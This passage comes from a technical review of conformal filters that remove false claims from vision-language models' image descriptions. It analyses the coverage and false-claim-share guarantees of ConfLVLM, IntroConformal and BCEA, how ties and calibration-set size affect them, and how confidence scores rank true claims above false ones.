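At zero tolerance, this applies to about 50.7% of GPT-4o-mini's descriptions. Suppose a user sets a target of 40%. With 400 calibration responses, $k$ is 161, and the 161st smallest value is almost certainly $-\infty$, since about 203 of the values are. The filter then deletes nothing and coverage is 50.7%, well above the supposed upper limit of 40.25%.

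No threshold could bring coverage down to 40%. The filter can only delete claims, and under a monotone loss, deleting claims never makes an acceptable response unacceptable. Coverage therefore never falls below that of the raw output. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that breaking ties at random restores the upper bound on the rank. For a claim filter, this would reorder the tied responses but wouldn't make any of them unacceptable.

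At a target of 90% these ties are harmless, because the 361st value lies far beyond the block at $-\infty$. This matters because, by a bound in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues, coverage exceeds the target by at most the expected share of values equal to the threshold.

Ties at finite values arise when a score can take only a few values. Mohri and Hashimoto's preferred score counts how many of five alternative answers contain a claim, so it has only six possible values. The effect of these ties on coverage depends on how the filter treats a claim that scores exactly $\hat\tau$. ConfLVLM deletes the claim, so ties can only raise coverage, but Mohri and Hashimoto's filter keeps it, so ties can lower coverage below the target.

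If all claims had the same score, their filter would keep all of them whenever $\hat\tau$ equalled that score. LLaVA-1.5's coverage would then stay at 12.2%, even with a target of 90%. For this kind of filter, the lower bound too depends on there being no ties at finite values. Mohri and Hashimoto prevent ties by using GPT-4's stated confidence as a tie-breaker and adding a little random noise.

### An average over calibration sets and new responses

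The probability in the guarantee is taken over random draws of both the calibration set and the new response. It is not a probability for a particular image, because once the threshold and the response are fixed, the filtered text is either acceptable or not.

The guarantee applies to average coverage across all images, so coverage can fall below the target for some types of image. For example, if half of the images are simple and reach 99% coverage, the average is still 90% when the cluttered half reaches only 81%. Cherian and colleagues found such differences in biographies, where Mohri and Hashimoto's method was less reliable for people the model's training data probably contained little about.

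Nor does every calibration set produce a threshold with 90% coverage. A developer usually calibrates once and then filters thousands of responses, so the coverage of that one threshold matters more than the average over all the thresholds that might have resulted. Angelopoulos and colleagues derive how it varies. If the responses are independent draws from one distribution (a stronger assumption than exchangeability) and there are no ties, the long-run coverage of a calibrated threshold follows a Beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n + 1 - k$. For a target of 90% this gives:

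| Calibration responses | Position $k$ | Average coverage | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46 | 90.2% | 4.1 points |
| 100 | 91 | 90.1% | 3.0 points |
| 400 | 361 | 90.0% | 1.5 points |
| 1,000 | 901 | 90.0% | 0.9 points |

A larger calibration set barely changes the average coverage, but it makes a threshold with coverage far below the target less likely. With 400 responses, about 95% of calibration sets give coverage between 87% and 93%. With the nine responses in the example above and a target of 80%, the standard deviation of coverage is 12 percentage points, and one calibration set in five gives coverage below 70%.

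A developer who wants a promise about the specific threshold in use can aim for slightly higher coverage. With 400 responses, taking the 371st smallest value instead of the 361st raises average coverage to 92.5% and reduces the chance that the threshold's true coverage is below 90% to under 5%.

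## Whether measured coverage matches the target in repeated trials

Li and colleagues found that measured coverage matched the target for every model and confidence score they tried. This suggests they implemented the procedure correctly. It is much weaker evidence about coverage on new images, because their test produces a match almost regardless of the data.

### Fifty random splits

For each model, Li and colleagues had labelled responses to 500 images. A single trial works as follows:

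1. Draw 400 responses at random as the calibration set.
2. Use them to set the threshold for the chosen target.
3. Filter the remaining 100 responses and record the share whose loss is within the tolerance.

The experiment consisted of 50 trials, each with a new random split. A plot compares measured coverage with targets from about 60% to 90%. If the filter provides the promised coverage, the points lie close to the diagonal, where measured coverage equals the target.

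Each trial uses a new split of the same descriptions, claims, scores and labels, so it takes almost no computing time once the scores exist. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), a widely used tutorial, recommends this check for conformal methods in general. It advises storing the scores and suggests using at least 100 splits.

### Results at zero tolerance

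The table shows how many filtered photo descriptions still contained an error. The scores came from CLIP-ViT-Large, the larger of the two CLIP versions in the experiment. The last row gives the value derived from the counting argument for 400 calibration responses.

| Model | Responses with an error, target 90% | Responses with an error, target 70% |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 10.2% | 29.1% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 9.4% | 30.6% |
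| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 10.5% | 30.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Expected | 10.0% | 29.9% |

The models differ widely before filtering, when between 49% and 88% of their descriptions contain an error. After filtering, they are almost indistinguishable.

Li and colleagues ran the same test on three medical models' X-ray reports and two models' descriptions of invoices. They scored the X-ray claims with BiomedCLIP, a model that compares biomedical images with text, and the invoice claims with LayoutLMv3, a model for scanned documents. They also tried three scores based on the vision-language models' own token probabilities. They report that coverage matched the target in both tasks, despite the stricter labelling of X-ray claims, but they published these results as plots without percentages.

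### How much deviation is noise

Measured coverage for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision was 89.5%, slightly below the 90% target. This doesn't breach the guarantee, because measured coverage varies by chance.

Measured coverage varies between trials for two reasons. First, each calibration set gives a slightly different threshold. With 400 calibration responses and a target of 90%, the true coverage of the threshold follows a Beta(361, 40) distribution, whose standard deviation is about 1.5 percentage points. Second, 100 test responses give only a rough measurement of that coverage. If the true coverage is exactly 90%, the number of acceptable responses among 100 has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.9 \times 0.1} = 3$. Adding the variances gives a standard deviation of about 3.3 points for one trial, with the small test set causing about four fifths of the variance. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample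 Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) derives the full distribution of measured coverage, which is beta-binomial.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* gives a formula for the average over several trials. With $n$ calibration responses, $m$ test responses, $R$ trials and $k$ as the position of the threshold in the sorted list, the standard deviation is

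$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,(n+1-k)\,(n+m+1)}{m\,R\,(n+1)^2\,(n+2)}}.$$

For $n = 400$, $m = 100$, $R = 50$ and $k = 361$, the standard deviation is about 0.47 points, so Llama's 89.5% is only 1.1 standard deviations below the expected 90.02%. The other three models' results are also within the expected variation, as are all four results at the 70% target, where the standard deviation is about 0.72 points. At the 90% target, an average below about 89% or above about 91% would be a reason to look for a mistake.

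The formula assumes independent trials, but the 50 splits all reuse the same 500 responses. The formula still holds if no two response thresholds are equal. The result of a trial then depends only on which positions in the sorted list of 500 thresholds go into the calibration set, and each split draws those positions independently.

A single trial is far less informative than the average of 50. Even if everything works correctly, about 19 trials in 20 give a measured coverage between 83% and 96%, and about four in ten give less than 90%.

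### Calibration sets of 50 to 400 responses

Li and colleagues also varied the size of the calibration set from 50 to 400, using Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and 50 random splits for each size. They tested three settings: a target of 90% with a tolerance of 0, 80% with a tolerance of 1, and 70% with a tolerance of 2. Larger calibration sets reduced the variation between trials, while coverage stayed at the target and the share of claims removed stayed about the same.

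The formula predicts the same pattern. For a target of 90% and 100 test responses, it gives:

| Calibration responses | Expected coverage | Standard deviation, one trial | Standard deviation, average of 50 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90.2% | 5.1 points | 0.7 points |
| 100 | 90.1% | 4.2 points | 0.6 points |
| 200 | 90.0% | 3.7 points | 0.5 points |
| 400 | 90.0% | 3.3 points | 0.5 points |

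Increasing the calibration set from 100 to 400 responses reduces the standard deviation of a single trial's measured coverage by less than one percentage point, because the noise from the 100 test responses remains. The benefit is larger for someone who has to rely on one threshold, because the standard deviation of that threshold's true coverage halves.

The method of Atabuzzaman and colleagues behaves differently. It limits the average share of false claims instead of guaranteeing coverage, and it adds a safety margin to the share measured on the calibration set. When they varied the calibration set over the same range of sizes, the error rate approached its limit from below as the set grew, so small sets made the filter stricter than necessary. For the setting they use, the margin is $\sqrt{\ln(10)/(2n)}$, which is 5.4 points with 400 responses and 10.7 points with 100. With 100 responses,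 the margin alone exceeds the 10% limit, so no threshold can qualify. This fits their finding that the share of empty responses dropped substantially between 100 and 200 calibration responses.

### Why the average has to match

Exchangeability has to be assumed when a filter is used on new images, but the repeated-split test guarantees it by randomly choosing which of the 500 responses go into the calibration set. If there are no ties, average coverage at the 90% target must therefore be near 361/401, regardless of which model wrote the responses or which score the filter uses.

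If the 500 response thresholds were replaced with the numbers from 1 to 500, the results of the 50 trials would follow the same distribution as those of a real filter, even though no image, model or label would be involved. The close match between measured and target coverage in the experiments therefore doesn't depend on the quality of the scores or the labels.

Li and colleagues include a baseline that scores each claim by its log probability given only the text prompt, to show what language patterns alone can achieve. The filter still reached its target coverage with this score, even though the score doesn't use the image. Coverage therefore can't show which score is best. To rank scores, researchers have to compare how many true claims each one deletes at the same target.

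The same problem affects comparisons with methods that have no adjustable target. On 100 photographs, Li and colleagues measured how many of LLaVA-1.5's responses were free of false claims after each of several methods had processed them:

| Method | How it finds false claims | Responses without a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| ConfLVLM | deletes claims below a calibrated threshold | 90% |
| Woodpecker | compares claims with objects that other models detect in the image | 41% |
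| Chain-of-Verification | asks the model to check each claim separately | 23% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | compares the model's predictions for the original image and a distorted one | 20–24% |
| Instruction contrastive decoding | compares its predictions for the original instruction and an altered one | 26–27% |

The figures for the other methods measure how well they work, but ConfLVLM's 90% reflects its chosen target. With a target of 70%, it would have scored about 70%. Atabuzzaman and colleagues later added their own filter to this comparison, and it scored 91%. That is one more response out of 100 than ConfLVLM, far too small a difference to distinguish the two filters.

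### Mistakes that the test can reveal

Random splits can still reveal mistakes in the procedure, such as a filter that treats calibration and test responses differently. Xu and colleagues studied a system that can zoom in on an image or crop it to gather more evidence about an uncertain claim. When they added this step to a filter that was already calibrated, the guarantee no longer held, because the new scores were not exchangeable with the calibration scores. They restored the guarantee by making the whole evidence-gathering process part of the score and recalibrating. A repeated-split test could expose the fault if it ran the extra step only on the test responses, as the faulty system would.

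Small mistakes are harder to find. Forgetting the "+1" in the calibration formula lowers expected coverage by only 0.25 points, about half the standard deviation of an average over 50 trials. A developer would need more than 700 trials for the difference to be twice the standard deviation. Trials take little compute, so a developer could easily run 10,000 and reduce the standard deviation to about 0.03 points.

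Measured coverage also depends on how the developer calculates it. A common shortcut is to count a test response as acceptable if its response threshold is at or below the calibrated threshold. This works for the loss that Li and colleagues use, but it can miss a serious failure if deleting a true claim can increase the loss. In the earlier example with descriptions of a harbour and an office, the shortcut would give 80% coverage although only 10% of the filtered responses are acceptable. The developer would detect this failure by calculating the loss of the claims that remain after filtering.

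### When the filter removes nothing

A tolerance above zero makes the published error rates easy to misread. Li and colleagues define the error rate as the share of responses with at least one error of any kind, even if the total error is within the tolerance. At a tolerance of 2, the rates for photographs were as follows:

| Model | Responses with an error, target 90% | Responses with an error, target 70% |
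|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 21.2% | 53.6% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 28.8% | 64.8% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 23.2% | 62.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.5% | 49.3% |

These figures are consistent with the targets. If LLaVA-1.5 had exactly 90% coverage, 10% of its responses would have a loss above 2, and another 11.2% would contain one or two minor errors that the user has agreed to accept.

Li and colleagues plot coverage at this tolerance without stating percentages, but the average loss and error rate give a lower limit. Every response with an error adds at least 1 to the total loss, and an unacceptable one adds at least 3. The share of unacceptable responses therefore can't exceed half the difference between the average loss and the error rate. For LLaVA-1.5 at the 90% target, this is $(0.529 - 0.212)/2$, or about 16%, so coverage is at least 84%. The lower limits for the other models are between 84%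 and 87%. These limits are consistent with 90% coverage but don't confirm it.

GPT-4o-mini's 49.3% at the 70% target is the same as its error rate without a filter. The filter removed none of the false claims because enough responses were already acceptable:

| Unfiltered responses by GPT-4o-mini | Share of all responses | Acceptable at a tolerance of 2? |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 50.7% | yes |
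| Loss of 1 or 2 | about 19% or more | yes |
| Loss of 3 or more | about 30% or less | no |

An error rate of 49.3% is compatible with a target of 70% because the error rate includes responses with minor errors, while the target limits only the share of responses whose loss is above 2.

With 400 calibration responses and a target of 70%, the filter keeps every claim if at least 281 of the responses are acceptable without filtering. The number of acceptable responses varies by about four from split to split, so the unfiltered coverage was probably about 72% or more. If it had been lower, the filter would have deleted claims in a noticeable share of the 50 trials.

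Lowering the target further would not change coverage, so a point above the diagonal can mean that the model's unfiltered responses are already better than the user requires.

### What a stronger check would report

Averages over 50 trials don't show how often an unlucky calibration set leads to low coverage. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains that this depends on the lower tail of the coverage distribution. With 400 calibration responses and a target of 90%, about 9% of calibration sets produce a threshold with a true coverage below 88%. A histogram of the results from all trials, or at least their standard deviation, would show users this risk. It would also make some mistakes easier to spot, since the theory predicts the whole distribution, not just its average.

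Random splits can't show how coverage changes when new images differ from the original 500. Researchers could test this by calibrating the filter once, then measuring coverage at the same threshold on a new set of images collected in the setting where people will use the filter. This set should provide many more than 100 test responses. With 100, a fall in coverage from 90% to 85% is only about 1.5 times the combined standard deviation from calibration and measurement. With 1,000, that standard deviation is about 1.8 points, so the same fall is nearly three times as large and easier to distinguish from chance.

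Reporting coverage separately for each group would show whether high coverage in one group hides low coverage in another. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* suggests measuring coverage in each group and reporting the lowest value. Li and colleagues mention fairness between groups of patients as a reason to want a guarantee for each group.

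Coverage within a group, unlike the overall average, can differ from the target even when the splits are random, so it provides information about the data. But measuring it requires more labels. If only 50 of the 500 X-rays come from a group, the standard deviation of its measured coverage is about four points. Running more trials doesn't solve this, because every trial draws on the same 50 X-rays.

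The tutorial also suggests grouping results by prediction set size. For a claim filter, the natural equivalent is the number of claims it keeps, which would separate empty responses from those that still contain text.

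## Filters that limit the share of false claims

At zero tolerance, a filter with a coverage guarantee treats a description with one false claim in twenty the same as one in which every claim is false. Two filters for vision-language models limit the share of false claims instead. IntroConformal, by Atabuzzaman and colleagues, limits the average share per response. Budgeted Conformal Evidence Acquisition (BCEA), by Xu and colleagues, limits the share among all the claims the filter keeps. These two shares can differ widely on the same output.

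### Five descriptions, three numbers

Suppose a filter has processed five descriptions (the numbers are invented):

| Description | Claims kept | False claims kept | False-claim share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Street | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| Beach | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Office | 0 | 0 | 0% (empty) |

Three of the five descriptions contain no false claims, so coverage at zero tolerance is 60%. The average share of false claims per response is (10 + 0 + 100 + 0 + 0)/5 = 22%. Two of the 20 claims the filter kept are false, so the pooled share is 10%. The filter would therefore meet a 10% limit on the pooled share but not on the average share, and its coverage would be far below 90%.

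If $K$ is the number of claims kept in a response and $F$ the number of those that are false, the three promises are

$$P(L \le \lambda) \ge 1-\alpha, \qquad E\!\left[\frac{F}{K}\right] \le \alpha, \qquad \frac{E[F]}{E[K]} \le \alpha,$$

where $L$ is the loss and $F/K$ counts as 0 for an empty response.

The average share can't exceed the proportion of responses with an error, because a response without errors contributes 0 and any other contributes at most 1. Coverage of 90% at zero tolerance therefore limits the average share to at most 10%, but it doesn't limit the pooled share. If a filter removes every claim from 90% of responses and leaves only one claim, a false one, in each of the rest, coverage is 90% and the average share is 10%, but the pooled share is 100%.

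IntroConformal and BCEA also treat unlucky calibration sets differently from ConfLVLM, whose response-level theorem averages over calibration sets. The two share-based filters aim to find a threshold that keeps the share of false claims within the limit with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the calibration set, and both use $\delta = 0.1$.

### How IntroConformal tests a threshold

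Like the loss in the harbour and office example, the average share of false claims isn't monotone in the threshold. Deleting a true claim from the market description raises that description's share from 1/10 to 1/9. The counting argument behind ConfLVLM therefore doesn't apply directly here.

Atabuzzaman and colleagues instead use a method from *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021), developed for losses of any shape. For each candidate threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the true average loss is above the limit, and it accepts the threshold only if the calibration data provide enough evidence against that hypothesis.

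The evidence comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If $\hat R(\tau)$ is the average share over $n$ independent calibration responses and $R(\tau)$ is the true average, then for a threshold fixed in advance,

$$P\big(\hat R(\tau) \le R(\tau) - x\big) \le e^{-2nx^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to $\delta$ gives IntroConformal's safety margin, $x = \sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$, which is 0.054 for $n = 400$ and $\delta = 0.1$.

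A threshold passes at a limit of 0.10 if its average share of false claims on the calibration set is at most 0.10 − 0.054 = 0.046. IntroConformal uses the lowest threshold that passes.

### Why the guaranteed level is 0.170

A 10% risk of error for each threshold becomes a much larger risk if the filter tries thousands of them and keeps the most permissive one that passes. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides $\delta$ by the number of candidates $m$. Atabuzzaman and colleagues allow for up to 50 claims in each of 400 responses, and each claim's score can serve as a threshold, so $m$ is at most 20,000. The margin becomes

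$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(20{,}000/0.1)}{800}} = \sqrt{\frac{12.206}{800}} \approx 0.124.$$

They leave the cut-off at 0.046 and accept a weaker promise that, with probability at least 90%, the true average share of false claims is at most 0.046 + 0.124 = 0.170. They state this level and call it a demonstration rather than a recommendation for deployment.

The algorithm can also do the opposite and keep the promised limit at 0.10 while tightening the cut-off. This is impossible with 400 responses because the margin of 0.124 already exceeds the limit, so even a cut-off that left no false claims in the calibration set would fail. More than 600 labelled responses would be needed for any cut-off to pass.

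Much of this difficulty comes from the simple form of Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores the fact that a loss with a small average can't vary much. *Learn then Test* uses a sharper form, in which the probability that a threshold with true average $b$ shows a calibration average of $a$ or less is at most

$$e^{-n\,h(a,b)}, \qquad h(a,b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

The table gives the level that each form guarantees for a threshold with a calibration average of 0.046, when $n = 400$ and $\delta = 0.1$. The row for 3,200 thresholds corresponds to LLaVA-1.5's average of about eight claims per description.

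| Thresholds allowed for | Margin, simple form | Guaranteed level, simple form | Guaranteed level, sharper form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.054 | 0.100 | 0.072 |
| 17 | 0.080 | 0.126 | 0.088 |
| 100 | 0.093 | 0.139 | 0.096 |
| 3,200 | 0.114 | 0.160 | 0.110 |
| 20,000 | 0.124 | 0.170 | 0.117 |

The number of thresholds has a limited effect because it enters through a logarithm. Switching to the sharper form helps more, and would reduce IntroConformal's guaranteed level from 0.170 to about 0.117 without new data. It would also make a true 0.10 guarantee possible with 20,000 thresholds if the average share of false claims on the calibration set were no more than about 3.5%.

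### Measured shares

Atabuzzaman and colleagues tested two confidence scores of their own. Semantic stability compares the model's internal representations of a claim in its middle and late layers. Verification probability comes from asking the model whether the claim is true and reading off the probability of "Yes". The test sets contained 100 photographs, 116 images of birds, cars and dogs, and 100 invoices. The average shares of false claims were:

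| Task | Model | Semantic stability | Verification probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | LLaVA-1.5 | 0.030 | 0.054 |
| Photographs | Phi-3.5-vision | 0.042 | 0.065 |
| Photographs | Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.067 | 0.037 |
| Photographs | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.075 | 0.045 |
| Photographs | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.070 | 0.036 |
| Birds, cars and dogs | LLaVA-1.5 | 0.052 | 0.003 |
| Birds, cars and dogs | Phi-3.5-vision | 0.039 | 0.059 |
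| Invoices | LLaVA-1.5 | 0.020 | 0.075 |
| Invoices | Phi-3.5-vision | 0.035 | 0.020 |

All 18 values are below 0.10, well below the guaranteed 0.170. Their mean is 0.046, the same as the cut-off on the calibration set. As with measured coverage, this agreement suggests that the calibration works but is little help in judging which score is better.

The average share of false claims can be low even when the remaining text is poor, because empty responses count as 0. With semantic stability, the filter removed all text from 91% of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of birds, cars and dogs, leaving only 10 or 11 of the 116 with any text. The average over all 116 was 0.052, so on average more than half of the claims in each remaining description were false. With verification probability, the two Qwen models had no empty descriptions, so their averages of 0.045 and 0.036 describe the text a reader would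 see.

Atabuzzaman and colleagues treat their bound as equivalent to a guarantee that at least 83% of the retained claims are correct in expectation. That guarantee would limit the pooled share of false claims, but their bound limits only the average share, so the guarantee doesn't follow. In the example with five descriptions, the two shares differ by 12 percentage points, and the gap can be far larger when many responses are empty.

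Their comparison with ConfLVLM has a similar problem. For LLaVA-1.5, Phi-3.5-vision and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision on photographs, the "risk" they list for ConfLVLM matches Li and colleagues' published proportion of responses with at least one error at a 90% target. A response with one false claim out of four would add 1 to ConfLVLM's total but only 0.25 to IntroConformal's, so the column doesn't show which filter leaves fewer false claims for these three models.

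### How BCEA limits the pooled share

Xu and colleagues calibrate on one claim per image so that the claims can be treated as independent draws. Their proof relies on a binomial calculation, which would be invalid with several claims about the same image because those tend to be wrong together.

For a fixed threshold, suppose the filter keeps $N$ calibration claims, of which $k$ are false. If $R$ is the true share of false claims at this threshold, then $k$ follows a binomial distribution with parameters $N$ and $R$. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the value of $R$ at which the probability of $k$ or fewer false claims is $\delta'$. It uses the binomial distribution itself, unlike Hoeffding's inequality.

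BCEA checks 17 thresholds, spaced evenly from −4 to 4, and sets $\delta' = 0.1/17 \approx 0.0059$. To pass at a limit of 10%, a threshold that keeps no false claims must keep at least 49 calibration claims. A threshold that keeps 345 of 1,500 claims (23%) can pass with at most about 20 false ones, which is just under 6% of the claims it keeps.

The validity proof has four steps:

1. The developer fixes the scoring procedure before seeing the calibration claims, so scoring them leaves them independent and identically distributed.
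2. At each threshold in the fixed grid, the number of false claims among those kept is binomial.
3. The bound therefore passes a given unsafe threshold with probability at most $\delta/17$.
4. Adding up these probabilities gives at most $\delta$ for the whole grid, so the lowest threshold that passes is safe with probability at least $1-\delta$.

No step requires the false-claim share to fall as the threshold rises.

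*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* describes a method that doesn't need a grid. It assigns a loss of 1 to a false claim that the filter keeps, 0 to a true claim that it keeps and $\alpha$ to a claim that it removes. The average loss is at most $\alpha$ exactly when the pooled share is at most $\alpha$. The bound on the average loss has an extra term that depends on how far the threshold moves when one labelled claim is left out. Any excess in the average loss is divided by the answer rate to give the excess in the share of false claims among those kept, so one percentage point becomes four if the filter keeps a quarter of the claims.

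### A second look at uncertain claims

BCEA's basic score measures how much the model's probability for a claim rises when the model is given the image instead of a black rectangle. The full image may show a small object in too little detail, so BCEA can score the claim again on five overlapping crops, one in each corner and one in the centre, and use the highest result.

The new score can never be lower than the old one, so a filter that keeps its old threshold retains every claim it kept before and possibly some more. Suppose it originally kept 20 claims, two of them false. If the crops lift the scores of ten more claims above the threshold and three of those are false, the share of false claims rises from 10% to 5/30, or about 17%. The old calibration does not cover the ten additional claims, so BCEA recalibrates on the new scores.

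Crops also raise the scores of false claims, so using them for every claim isn't always worthwhile. The "gated" version uses them only when the basic score falls within a borderline band. The limits of the band must be numbers fixed beforehand. If they were, say, the middle half of the calibration scores, each claim's treatment would depend on the rest of the calibration set, and the first step of the proof would fail. BCEA allows seven bands and 17 thresholds, so it divides $\delta$ by 119. A threshold with no false claims then has to keep 68 calibration claims instead of 49 to pass at 10%.

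### Results over 300 splits

Xu and colleagues built one claim about whether an object is present for each of 3,000 COCO images and scored the claims with LLaVA-1.5. They split the claims in half at random 300 times, each time calibrating on one half and testing on the other. Each cell gives the answer rate, then the percentage of splits in which the share of false claims in the test half was above the limit.

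| Filter | Limit 5% | Limit 10% | Limit 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crops, exact | 14% / 0% | 23% / 0% | 28% / 0% |
| No crops, exact, $\delta$ divided by 119 | 4% / 0% | 23% / 0% | 24% / 0% |
| Crops for every claim, exact | 7% / 0% | 22% / 0% | 41% / 0% |
| Gated crops, exact | 6% / 0% | 32% / 0% | 42% / 0% |
| Crops, uncorrected ("practical") | 32% / 21% | 43% / 11% | 52% / 16% |
| Crops, no safety margin | 37% / 55% | 45% / 47% | 55% / 48% |
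| Crops, old threshold | 47% / 100% | 60% / 100% | 80% / 100% |

At a limit of 10%, gating raises the answer rate from 23% to 32% but needs about two extra model runs per claim. At 5%, it lowers the answer rate from 14% to 6%. Xu and colleagues attribute this drop to the larger correction, since the filter without crops falls to 4% when the same correction is applied to it. In this test, the simple filter is the better choice for a user who needs a 5% limit.

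Reusing the old threshold broke the limit in every split, which chance can't explain. The uncorrected version has no proven guarantee, because it tries every calibration score as a threshold and doesn't correct for the search. Its violations are harder to interpret. The table counts how often the share of false claims in a finite test half exceeds the limit, while $\delta$ restricts how often the true share does. The violation rates of 11% to 21% are therefore not directly comparable with the 10% that $\delta$ permits, although Xu and colleagues call this version mildly anti-conservative on that basis.

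A rough calculation shows how much sampling noise the test half adds. If the share of false claims in the calibration half is right at the limit, the test half should exceed the limit in about half of the splits. The filter without a safety margin fits this, exceeding the limit in 47% to 55% of splits. A 90% upper bound keeps the calibration share about 1.28 standard deviations below the limit. The difference between two equal halves has a standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, so the test half should exceed the limit in about 18% of splits. The uncorrected version's results are close to this, and they neither show nor rule out that its true error exceeds the limit more than 10% of the time.

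By the same reasoning, the absence of violations for the exact filters indicates a comfortable margin, but it doesn't show that their probability of false certification is zero. The 300 splits also reuse one set of claims, so they aren't 300 independent tests.

Meeting the proof's requirements is practical with 1,500 calibration claims but not with a few hundred. When Xu and colleagues repeated the exact test on four models with about 500 images each, the filter without crops kept almost no claims at a 10% limit, and the version with crops kept between 0% and 4%. At a 20% limit, the answer rate was between 0% and 15% without crops and between 4% and 25% with them. Raising the required confidence by reducing $\delta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the answer rate only from 23% to 19% on the 3,000 claims, at a 10% limit and with crops chosen by CLIP.

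### Claims from the model's own captions

The 3,000 claims came from image annotations, so Xu and colleagues also tested BCEA on captions written by LLaVA-1.5. A program extracted the COCO objects that each caption mentioned and compared them with the annotations. It then chose one mention at random from each of 1,563 captions. False claims made up 20.6% of this sample.

| Limit | No crops, exact | Crops, exact | Crops, uncorrected |
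|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 30% / 16% |
| 10% | 24% / 0% | 34% / 0% | 67% / 17% |
| 20% | 75% / 0% | 74% / 1% | 94% / 17% |

The cells again give answer rates and violations. At a limit of 10%, the exact filter keeps 34% of claims with crops and 24% without them. The uncorrected filter keeps 67%, so requiring the proof loses about half of the claims that the same scores could otherwise keep. A limit of 20% is almost equal to the share of false claims before filtering, and crops no longer help.

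The guarantee covers a randomly chosen object from a randomly chosen caption, not all the objects in all the captions. Suppose half of the captions mention two objects, both correctly, and the other half mention ten, three of them wrongly. A random mention from a random caption has a 15% chance of being false, but 25% of all mentions are false. If longer captions contain a larger share of errors, a filter that meets its 10% limit on one claim per image can exceed it on complete captions. The test also leaves out colours, positions and numbers.

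### Thresholds taken from the calibration data

BCEA's proof requires a grid of candidate thresholds chosen beforehand. IntroConformal instead uses the scores of the calibration claims as candidates, which leaves a gap in its derivation. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a threshold that doesn't depend on the responses used to test it, but every candidate here is the score of a claim in one of those responses. Dividing $\delta$ by 20,000 corrects for the number of candidates but not for this dependence.

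The gap is easy to close. Each candidate depends on only one response, so the other 399 can still provide a valid test of it. Using 399 responses instead of 400 raises the margin from 0.1235 to 0.1237, and leaving one response out raises the average share of the rest by a factor of at most 400/399. The guaranteed level still rounds to 0.170, so the published number holds, but it needs this additional argument.

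*Learn then Test* also considers bounds that hold for all thresholds at once, including thresholds derived from the data. Angelopoulos and colleagues found these bounds very conservative for calibration sets smaller than about 100,000 examples.

A fixed grid of thresholds would correct the derivation and strengthen the guarantee. With 100 thresholds chosen in advance, the same cut-off of 0.046 guarantees a share of false claims of at most 0.139 under the simple form of Hoeffding's inequality and at most 0.096 under the sharper form. The sharper form would therefore allow IntroConformal to meet the 10% limit its users ask for with the 400 responses it already has.

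However, the grid has to suit the score. Verification probabilities lie between 0 and 1, and the calibrated threshold for LLaVA-1.5's photograph descriptions was 0.940, so most of the grid should lie near the top of the range. Semantic stability needs much finer steps. For the same descriptions, true claims averaged 0.8689 and false claims 0.8674, so a grid with steps of 0.01 would have no threshold between the two averages. A developer can use a separate set of responses to place the grid, as long as those responses are not used in the calibration.

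With a fixed grid, the developer could avoid the correction for multiple thresholds by using fixed-sequence testing, which starts at the strictest threshold and moves down one step at a time until a threshold fails. Each test can use the full $\delta$, so the simple margin of 0.054 is enough for a guaranteed level of 0.10. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) uses this procedure to limit the average share of false items in recommendation lists, starting with short lists and letting them grow. In a claim filter, however, the average share of false claims can rise and fall as the threshold drops, so an early failure would stop the search even if a lower threshold that keeps many more claims would have passed.

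## Which confidence scores tell true claims from false ones

A filter can achieve its promised coverage with any confidence score, even a random one, but it keeps more true claims if the score ranks them above the false ones. In the widest published comparison of scores on models' own descriptions, the best score came from asking the model whether its claim was true. Scores based on token probabilities work fairly well for claims that an object is present, but much less well across claims of all kinds.

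The usual measure of ranking quality is AUROC, the probability that a random true claim scores above a random false one, with a tie counted as half. In the description of the dog on the bench, the true claims scored 0.92, 0.86 and 0.58, and the false ones scored 0.74 and 0.35. The true claim scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A score unrelated to truth gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means false claims tend to score higher than true ones.

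### Scores from token probabilities

A vision-language model can calculate the probability of any text, including a claim that a program has reworded. *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (2023) points out that the model can do this for all the tokens in parallel, because the whole text is already known. For a claim $c$ with tokens $c_1, \dots, c_m$, a prompt $X$ and an image $V$, the log probability is

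$$\log p(c \mid X, V) = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p(c_t \mid X, V, c_1, \dots, c_{t-1}).$$

Li and colleagues test this score and two others. One is their text-only baseline, $\log p(c \mid X)$. The other is the difference

$$\log p(c \mid X, V) - \log p(c \mid X) = \log \frac{p(c \mid X, V)}{p(c \mid X)},$$

which measures how much the image raises the probability of the claim. Information theory calls this quantity pointwise mutual information. *MASS* (2025) uses it to match images with texts, because a model can give a wrong token a high probability simply for having often seen it after the same words in training.

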